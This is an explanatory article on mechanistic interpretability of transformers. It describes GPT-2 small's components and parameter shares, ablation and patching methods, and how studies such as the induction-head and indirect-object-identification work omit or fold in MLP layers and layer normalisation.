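# Which parts of a transformer mechanistic interpretability studies analyse, and which they leave out

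## The parts of a transformer and the ways a study can leave one out

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers often compare it to reverse engineering, because they try to recover a network's algorithm from its weights, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled binary. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model.

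A transformer has several kinds of parts, and few studies try to explain all of them. Researchers may leave a part out by building a small model without it, holding it at a constant value, or letting it run without analysing it. They usually do this for practical reasons, because some parts are hard to analyse and others complicate the algebra. But leaving a part out limits how far a result generalises. For example, researchers who find a mechanism in a model without MLP layers still have to show that models with MLP layers use it.

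Mechanistic interpretability studies often analyse GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in February 2019 and which has all the parts discussed here. It is a decoder-only transformer, which means it processes text from left to right and, at each position, scores every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2's vocabulary contains 50,257 tokens.

### From a token to a prediction

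*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "The capital city of France is". A model that completes the prompt correctly gives its highest score to "Paris". It makes this prediction at the last position, so the token to trace through the model is "is".

The model first looks up the token's row in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It then adds a second vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token's position $i$ in the text:

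$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. Most newer models don't add a position vector here and instead include position in the attention calculation.

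GPT-2 small then passes the vector through 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, with a normalisation step (LN) in front of each:

$$y_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \mathrm{Attn}_i^{l,h}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x^{l-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^l = y_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\mathrm{LN}(y_i^l)\big)$$

Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Each attention layer has 12 heads, which work in parallel. Writing $\hat{x}$ for a normalised vector and leaving out bias terms, a head computes

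$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\hat{x}_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(\hat{x}_i W_Q)(\hat{x}_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ form the attention pattern. They are positive, sum to one, and determine how much position $i$ takes from each earlier position $j$. In the example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and copy something about that word into the residual stream at "is". Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the head's four matrices split into two independent pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention pattern, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from one position to another.

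The MLP layer (many papers call it the feed-forward network) treats each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each, and projects the outcome back down to 768:

$$n = g(\hat{y}\,W_{\mathrm{in}} + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{y}) = n\,W_{\mathrm{out}} + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for the entries of $n$, the values after the nonlinearity. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each block and 36,864 in all. Many newer models use a gated version of the feedforward layer, which has an extra weight matrix.

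The phrase "deeper MLP activations" is ambiguous. It can mean the neuron values, which lie deeper inside an MLP layer than the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. It can also mean the MLP layers late in the network, such as those in blocks 10 to 12. A study can cover one without the other. For example, it can measure what the last MLP layer adds to the residual stream without examining any neurons, or it can examine every neuron in the first block and no later layers. It is clearer to use "MLP activations" for the neuron values and "late MLP layers" for the layers near the end of the network.

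Normalisation rescales the vector before a layer reads it, which keeps training stable. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector $z$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu(z)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(z)$,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, a gain and a bias for each entry, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which drops the centring and divides by the root mean square:

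$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k z_k^2}} \odot \gamma$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, LayerNorm turns (2, 4, 6, 8) into about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46). Doubling the input to (4, 8, 12, 16) changes neither result. RMSNorm keeps the vector's direction but discards its length, and LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean.

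After the twelfth block comes one more normalisation step, and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at "is" into 50,257 logits, one score for each possible next token:

$$\mathrm{logits} = \mathrm{LN}(x_i^{12})\,W_U$$

A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector that reaches the final normalisation is the sum of 157 vectors (the embedding, the outputs of 144 attention heads and the outputs of 12 MLP layers) and some bias terms. Much of mechanistic interpretability relies on this sum, because it lets researchers ask what each of the 157 vectors contributed to the score of "Paris".

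### Where the parameters are

In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) calculate from GPT-2 small's dimensions that it has 124,439,808 parameters. OpenAI's original paper reported 117 million. *TwIST* (2025), a paper on training subnetworks of transformers, gives formulas for the size of an attention layer, a feed-forward layer and a normalisation step. Under these formulas, the total divides as follows.

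| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding, which also serves as the unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 | 31.0% |
| Position embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 | 0.6% |
| Attention layers | 12 × (4 × 768² + 4 × 768) | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| MLP layers | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768) | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
| Normalisation | 25 × 2 × 768 | 38,400 | 0.03% |

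The unembedding is not listed separately because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A count on a working copy of the model may give a slightly different total. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) explains that the training code llm.c pads the vocabulary to 50,304 entries because computation is faster with matrices of that size. The 47 dummy rows add 36,096 parameters, almost as many as all the normalisation parameters in the model.

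On these figures, a study that covers only attention heads deals with less than a quarter of the model's parameters. Normalisation has only 38,400 learned numbers, but it affects every route from an input token to the logits. All these routes run through the final normalisation step, and any route that enters an attention or MLP layer also runs through that layer's own normalisation. The learned numbers are also the lesser part of what normalisation does, because the model computes the divisor $\sigma(z)$ afresh at every position and stores no parameter for it. The token embedding holds 31% of the parameters, but the model uses only one row of 768 numbers to embed a given token. Only the unembedding step uses the whole matrix.

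A part's parameter count is a poor guide to whether a study can safely ignore it. Researchers find out what a part does by interfering with it.

### Methods for testing and describing a part

In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative and records how the model's predictions change. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, so they used the average over a set of reference sentences instead. But an average can be a value that the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of a component whose outputs all lie on a circle, so that their mean is the centre. Resampling avoids this problem by inserting the component's output on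 another real input.

Activation patching isolates one piece of information by replacing a component's activation with one from a matched prompt. The researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is" and stores the activations from both runs. Copying one component's activation from the Italy run into the France run tests whether the component is necessary for the model to output "Paris". Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component alone can restore "Paris" to some degree in a run that would otherwise produce "Rome". Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", because a component that raises both equally does not change that difference.

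A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that carries out some behaviour. Researchers represent the model's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, so a circuit is a subgraph. The nodes can be as coarse as an attention layer or as fine as a single neuron. In earlier work on image models, they were features, meaning directions in activation space that stand for something recognisable. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that supplies the missing name at the end of a sentence about two people. For example, if the sentence introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave a drink to", the heads favour "Mary".

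Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour once the researcher has ablated everything outside it. Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness (the circuit contains every node that the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no others). However, "everything outside the circuit" covers only components within the study's scope. Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads and left all the MLP layers intact, so their faithfulness score compares the circuit's heads with the full set of heads, and does not measure how the heads would do without the rest of the network.

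Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to the others. A single neuron would then take part in many unrelated features, which would make its value hard to interpret. Networks might do this because space in the residual stream is limited. By the middle of GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons have written into a stream of 768 dimensions, or 24 neurons per dimension. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains unproven in large language models, and cite work in which neurons responded to several concepts even though the network had spare neurons.

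A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for undoing superposition. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights they leave unchanged. It learns a large dictionary of directions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

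Ideally, each direction that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds corresponds to one concept. Researchers can attach an SAE to almost any site, including the neuron values, the residual stream, or the output of an attention or MLP layer. Each SAE covers only the site it was trained on. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features SAEs find may have no causal role in the model.

### Five forms of omission

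A paper can leave out a component in five ways, and the conclusions it can still support depend on which of these it uses.

A component may be *absent* from the model under study. Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers with at most two layers, which had attention heads but no MLP layers. This supports exact statements about those small models and can show that a mechanism is possible with attention alone, but finding out whether a model with MLP layers uses the same mechanism requires a separate experiment. A component can also be removed after training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports removing LayerNorm from models up to GPT-2 XL, the largest in the GPT-2 family.

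A researcher can instead *fold* the component into its neighbours. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the researcher can multiply their weights together and drop a step. Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm's gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ fold into the layer that takes the normalised vector as input. The new model gives the same outputs as the original, so any claim about its outputs holds for both. But dividing by $\sigma(z)$ is not linear and cannot be folded in this way, so Elhage and colleagues say that layer normalisation merges into adjacent weights only "up to a variable scaling".

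*Freezing* handles the part of LayerNorm that folding cannot. The researcher runs the model on an input, records $\sigma(z)$, and then treats it as a fixed number, which makes all of LayerNorm linear apart from a constant. Other work freezes attention patterns in the same way. Freezing supports claims about how an observed output divides among the components on that particular input. The final $\sigma$ scales all 157 contributions equally, so their ranking holds even if the scale is in doubt. Freezing is less reliable for predicting what the model would do if a component behaved differently, because a real change would also alter $\sigma$.

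Other studies leave the component *running normally but unexplained*. Wang and colleagues state that they do not intervene on MLP layers, layer normalisation or embedding matrices in any experiment. All three still affect the results, but their effects are unattributed. The study can therefore support causal claims about what particular heads do while the rest of the network works as usual, but it cannot show that those heads are enough by themselves or that the other components contribute little.

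Finally, a study may *never measure* a component. Suppose researchers train an SAE only on the residual stream after block 6 of GPT-2 small. Blocks 7 to 12 run later, so they cannot affect the data. If the SAE finds a direction that tracks French place names, the researchers can say that this information is available after block 6, but not whether the later blocks use it. If the SAE finds no such direction, they cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept, since it may form in a later block.

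Papers often use more than one of these options. Elhage and colleagues, for example, removed the MLP layers and also ignored normalisation, on the grounds that most of it can be folded into the adjacent weights.

### Normalisation as the customary omission

Authors leave out normalisation more readily than any other component, and they usually say so. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, state in a footnote that they drop it from their equations, and add that interpretability studies often abstract it away to concentrate on how the components' outputs add up. Rai and colleagues omit it and the position embedding "for brevity", since in their view neither affects their discussion. Barez and colleagues leave it out for simplicity. Ferrando and colleagues give the LayerNorm formula in full, but a few pages later they write the logits as the final residual vector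 times $W_U$, with no normalisation in between.

These four reviews don't represent the whole field, but newcomers learn the notation from them, and all four present a simplified transformer whose outputs add up more neatly than those of GPT-2 or Llama. Rai and colleagues have to drop this simplification and put LayerNorm back into the formula when they describe the logit lens. This technique applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network to see which token the model ranks highest at that point.

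Barez and colleagues give the most careful defence of leaving out normalisation. They argue that, for a fixed input, the linear part of normalisation folds into neighbouring weights and the remaining scalar only rescales each component's contribution. This argument is sound for a single run, but ablation and activation patching compare two runs, and the scalar generally differs between them.

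## Attention heads studied alone: toy models and a GPT-2 name-prediction circuit

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues trained models with at most two layers, typically with 12 attention heads in each, and no MLP layers. They gave two reasons for leaving out the MLP layers. Attention heads raised problems that earlier circuit research on image models had not met, and studying heads alone let the researchers address those problems cleanly. They had also had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They found it hard to form hypotheses about neurons, except for some located about 5% of the way through a network, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They called the lack of MLP layers a major weakness of their work.

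They left normalisation out of the algebra, although their models contained it, because most of it folds into nearby weights. They also thought batch normalisation could replace it. Batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and variance after training, so it folds completely into the next layer. They noted that ignoring the models' actual normalisation makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different sets of layers, because those paths also go through different normalisation steps.

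### Expanding a one-layer model into paths

The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are $W_E[t_i]\,W_U$. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow each token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Adding an attention layer puts the outputs of the heads into the residual stream. The unembedding is linear, and so are the matrices that determine what each head copies, so the whole expression multiplies out into a sum:

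$$\mathrm{logits}_i = \underbrace{W_E[t_i]\,W_U}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, \underbrace{W_E[t_j]\,W^h_V W^h_O\,W_U}_{\text{path through head } h}$$

No position vector appears here because these models use position only when they compute queries and keys. Each term is a complete route from an input token to the logits. The direct path can carry only statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens. Each head adds to this independently of the other heads.

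This expansion is possible because the toy models omit MLP layers. The product $W_E W_V W_O W_U$ is a fixed table with a row for every token a head could attend to and a column for every token the model could predict. One entry might give the amount by which attending to "France" raises the logit of "Paris". A second table, $W_E W_Q W_K^\top W_E^\top$, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, apart from the effect of position. Researchers can compute both tables from the weights without running the model on any text.

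Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a predicted next token. For example, a head that attends from "in" back to "keep" can raise the logit of "mind". A single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the erroneous "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the attention table depends only on the first two tokens of each phrase and the output table only on the first and last.

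Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in these models use much of their capacity for copying. By one summary measure, based on the eigenvalues of each head's output table, 10 of 12 heads were copying heads. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each output table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is fully known but far too large for anyone to keep in mind at once.

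The expansion depends on a property of linear maps, $L(u+v) = L(u) + L(v)$. Attention is not fully linear either, because the softmax that produces the attention pattern is nonlinear, but this affects only the weights $a_{ij}$. If researchers record those weights on one run and freeze them, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to the sum of the contributions from all incoming paths. Suppose the direct path adds 3 to a neuron's input and an attention head adds −2. The neuron's input is then 1, which GPT-2's nonlinear function, GeLU, turns into about 0.84. Applying GeLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives about 2.95. The effect of each path depends on the value of the other, so the 0.84 can't be divided into a share for the direct path and a share for the head.

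Elhage and colleagues show that path expansion still works up to the input of each neuron in a one-layer model with an MLP. It also works after the last MLP layer, where a neuron's effect on the logits is linear in its value if one ignores normalisation. Between those two points, researchers have to work out what each neuron represents and, in deeper models, how one MLP layer affects the next.

### Induction heads

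In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of this composition, depending on whether the earlier output enters the later head's query, key or value. In the two-layer model they analysed, the important case was composition through keys, which produced *induction heads*. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it.

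Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. At "Potter", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes into the residual stream that it was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches positions that come right after a "Harry". "Potter" has a matching key because of what the first head wrote, so the induction head attends there and copies "Potter", raising its logit.

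This does not depend on which words usually go together. Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right positions. To check whether longer chains of heads mattered, they froze the attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly, substituting stored head outputs to limit how many heads a path could pass through. Chains in which one head's output fed another's value had only a small marginal effect on the model's predictions.

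The diagram was later corrected because a bug in a software library had hidden some of the composition between heads. The corrected version shows that two induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head is as important as before.

Elhage and colleagues reported that large models with MLP layers also form many induction heads, and that key composition is again their basic building block. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied whether induction heads account for in-context learning, the tendency of a model's predictions to improve as it processes more of a text. They described their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for larger models with MLP layers.

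Elhage and colleagues also saw limits to attention-only analysis. By their count, MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which matches GPT-2 small excluding its embeddings. They expected researchers to understand less than the remaining third without studying MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, with all its components in place, instead of a toy model. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to supply a missing name. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects.

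The main measure was the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens. The logit difference covers only the two names, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between them, but not why it predicts a name at all.

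Wang and colleagues sort the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and send a similar signal |
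| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the final "to" and copy the name to the output |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over much of the copying if the Name Movers fail |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The induction heads have a different role here than in the toy models. They help mark where the first "John" was, and the S-Inhibition heads then use this information. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

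They did test what the S-Inhibition heads transmit. They replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered sentences, in which either the identity of the repeated name or its position had changed. A simple formula described the resulting logit differences with an average error of 7%:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 when the name information is correct, −1 when it is reversed, and 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. When both were reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

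To find the heads, Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that tests one connection at a time. To measure the direct effect of head $h$ on a target, such as the query of a Name Mover head, they followed these steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head in both runs.
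2. Run the original sentence again with $h$ set to its output from the second version. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, but recompute the MLP layers and normalisation.
3. Record the value that now reaches the target.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only the target's value replaced, let the later layers respond, and measure the change in logit difference.

Researchers have to repeat the procedure for each head and over many sentences, which takes a lot of computation when there are many components to test. In the second step, "direct" effects exclude routes through other attention heads but include routes through MLP layers. Two of the three Name Mover heads are in the tenth block, so their "direct" effect on the logits includes any effect their output has through the last three MLP layers.

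To test whether Name Movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP layer, which researchers often treat as an extension of the embedding. They multiplied it by a head's output matrices and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for Name Movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head. This is good evidence that Name Movers copy names, but the names they copy have already passed through an MLP layer.

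### How well the circuit accounts for the behaviour

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. They didn't average over ordinary IOI sentences because those all repeat a name, and the average would have retained information about the repetition. The circuit also specifies the token positions at which each head matters, and it includes only 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

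Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. The three scores are as follows.

- **Faithfulness** compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model stay similar when both lose the same set of heads $K$. The incompleteness score $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. A search for the worst sets found scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.
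- **Minimality** asks whether each head makes a difference once some other heads are missing. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues needed the completeness test because of the Backup Name Movers. When they ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over. A circuit without the backups can be faithful and still fail to predict what happens when heads are ablated. A simpler circuit with half as many heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1, but did worse on the easier completeness tests. The sets with the worst scores mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain these sets.

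All these scores are for attention heads, because Wang and colleagues "do not intervene on MLPs, layer norms, or embedding matrices". They focused on heads because the task requires moving information between tokens. They list the effect of MLP layers and normalisation among the things they do not understand.

An appendix suggests what the focus on attention heads leaves out. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. Ablating any single later MLP layer had little effect, but ablating all the later ones together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The later layers may be able to compensate for one another, as the Name Movers do, which would explain why removing one at a time has so little effect.

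The 87% therefore compares two networks that both have all their MLP layers:

$$\frac{F(\text{26 heads} + \text{all MLP layers})}{F(\text{all heads} + \text{all MLP layers})} \approx 0.87$$

Suppose a head copies "Mary" in a form that the unembedding cannot use, and a later MLP layer converts it into a higher logit for "Mary". If researchers ablate every head outside the circuit but leave the MLP layer running, the circuit can score 100% even though an essential step happens outside it. The appendix shows that GPT-2 small fails at the task without its later MLP layers, even with all 144 heads, so the circuit's 26 heads are unlikely to be enough on their own.

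Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the paper, later tested the circuit with a stricter method called causal scrubbing. A researcher using this method states which paths through the network matter, then replaces the activations on all the others with activations from a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same. Variengien took the replacement activations from a sentence with the same template and random names.

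In his first experiment, Variengien allowed only the circuit's own heads, but kept MLP layers on every path of the circuit, as the original paper had done. The model kept 50% of its logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. In the second, he preserved only direct interactions between these heads, which removed the MLP layers between them. The model then kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points.

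The second experiment did not remove MLP layers from the model as a whole. The Name Movers took their keys and values from the first MLP layer at the positions of the two names, and Variengien allowed every path from the embeddings to that layer. He also allowed all paths, through any heads and MLP layers, from the embeddings to:

- the queries of the S-Inhibition heads at the last token;
- the queries of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads at the second "John";
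- the keys and values of the Duplicate Token heads at the first mention of each name;
- the values of the Previous Token heads at the same two positions.

Earlier parts of the model did much to prepare the attention heads' inputs, so the 22% doesn't measure the heads alone. This makes the drop from 50% more revealing, because the second experiment placed fewer restrictions than the first on what happened before the circuit but still recovered less. The most likely reason is that MLP layers between the heads do part of the computation.

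If the standard deviations describe variation among Variengien's 100 samples, the two averages should be accurate to about six percentage points, so the difference between 22% and 50% is unlikely to be chance. But the results vary so widely that neither average describes a typical prompt well. He suspected that different names activate different structures in the model. One of his figures is probably wrong, because he gives the same standard deviation in logits (2.127) for both experiments, but a standard deviation of 64% would correspond to about 2.4.

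Some of the gap between 50% and the original 87% comes from the test itself. Variengien notes that substituting values from another sentence does more damage than substituting averages, and that causal scrubbing restricts paths, while the faithfulness test restricts only heads. He concludes that the explanation is worse than the faithfulness score had led him to believe, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. He thinks the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter.

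A complete account can be hard to reach even in a model without MLP layers. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the same test on a two-layer attention-only model. The researchers started from a simple hypothesis much like that of Olsson and colleagues, but did not reach hypotheses that were fully specific or fully understandable to humans.

### Changed prompts

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit lists the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. This algorithm gives no answer if both names occur twice. They tested this case by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of a prompt, so that "Mary" also occurred twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Adding a third "John" instead made errors slightly rarer.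 The effect of repetition is consistent with the algorithm, but the model still chose correctly on more than three-quarters of the prompts for which the algorithm gives no answer.

Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts like these. They found that GPT-2 small uses the same 26 heads, with some additional input connections, and concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. It works even on prompts where the algorithm should fail, which they attribute to a mechanism they call "S2 Hacking".

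The ablation may also help the circuit on such prompts. The circuit includes the Duplicate Token heads only at the second "John". Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, so they also ablated these heads at the second "Mary", where the heads would otherwise signal that "Mary" is repeated too. The isolated circuit would lack this information, which counts against the right answer.

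Whether the model suppresses a repeated name also depends on the name's role in the sentence. An informal and undated LessWrong post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, tests prompts in which the correct name recurs inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park". In 128 matched pairs of prompts, accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%. The Duplicate Token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, but most of the S-Inhibition heads kept attending to the second "John". Some further computation, which the post does not identify, must therefore distinguish a repeated subject from a name repeated inside a place name.

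Words other than names can also greatly affect how often the model fails. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%). With the other seven objects, it failed on 7.5% of prompts. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%.

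These failure rates cannot be compared with the 99.3% success rate that Wang and colleagues report, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the right name. Any other word counted as a failure, even if the model ranked "Mary" above "John". Their result suggests that much of what determines the model's output lies outside the comparison of two names that the circuit was built to explain.

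Some of the heads also appear to have a more general function. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the circuits that GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, uses for IOI and for a task about the colours of objects. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same, although there is no settled way to measure overlap. An intervention based on this comparison raised the model's accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. An account limited to attention heads can therefore be useful for changing a model's behaviour, even if it is incomplete.

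### A version of the task that needs no MLP layers

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, looked for the smallest circuit that can do the task. He replaced the English sentences with short sequences of two names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, after which the model must give the name that was not repeated. He trained very small transformers on these sequences alone. The models had no MLP layers or normalisation, and their residual stream had eight dimensions.

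A model with one layer and one head learned that the answer was one of the two names in the prompt, but gave each a probability of about 50%. A second head in the same layer brought accuracy to 100%. Writing $c$ for the direction of the correct name and $w$ for the wrong one, the first head mostly adds $c + w$ to the residual stream and the second mostly adds $c - w$. The sum is

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c,$$

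so the wrong name cancels out. The division is not perfect, because the second head's output also has a component along $c + w$. A model with two layers and one head per layer solved the task in a different way, by passing information from the first head to the second. Its accuracy dropped by almost 100% when Adhikari removed the first head's output from the second head's query, and by about 93% when he removed it from the value.

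This shows that two attention heads can solve a much easier version of the task than GPT-2's. The model was trained only on this task, with six possible names and 60 possible sequences, and every training batch included all 60 sequences. Adhikari describes no test on unseen names or sequences, so perfect accuracy does not show that the model learned a general rule. GPT-2 has to recognise names among about 50,000 tokens, process varied sentences and use the same weights for every other kind of text.

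The joint ablation showed that GPT-2 small does not do the task without MLP layers, but the contribution of the later layers is less certain. Wang and colleagues replaced MLP outputs with averages, which preserve anything that is the same in every sentence, so the loss of performance suggests that the layers carry information that varies from prompt to prompt. Some of the loss could also occur because the average outputs of 11 layers may be a combination that the model never encounters. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to trace what individual MLP layers add at the positions of the names and at the end of the sentence.

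Other models may depend on MLP layers even more. According to an informal report, GPT-Neo, a family of open models with a design close to GPT-2's, relies on them to do IOI. This is weak evidence without a full circuit analysis, but if the report is correct, a circuit made only of attention heads would explain even less of how GPT-Neo does the task than it does for GPT-2.

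## Layer normalisation treated as a constant, then removed from GPT-2

Many studies fold most of LayerNorm into nearby weights and treat the remaining divisor as a constant. Researchers have since measured the errors this causes and retrained GPT-2 to work with a divisor that really is constant.

### The parts that fold

Suppose a layer reads the normalised vector through weights $W$ and a bias $b$. Write $x$ as a row of $d$ numbers, $\mathbf{1}$ for a row of $d$ ones, and $D_\gamma$ for the matrix with the gains $\gamma$ on its diagonal. The mean is a fixed linear function of the entries of $x$, so multiplying by a matrix can subtract it:

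$$x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1} = xC, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{1}$$

Substituting this into the LayerNorm formula gives

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\,W + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\;x\,\underbrace{C D_\gamma W}_{W'} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta W + b}_{b'}$$

Neither $W'$ nor $b'$ depends on $x$, so a researcher can calculate them once and use them in place of $W$ and $b$. Centring, gain and bias then need no separate steps. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) uses the same matrix, up to a constant factor, to fold a modified LayerNorm into GPT-2's weights. RMSNorm has only a gain to fold. GPT-2's embedding and unembedding share a matrix, so folding the final normalisation requires a separate copy for the unembedding.

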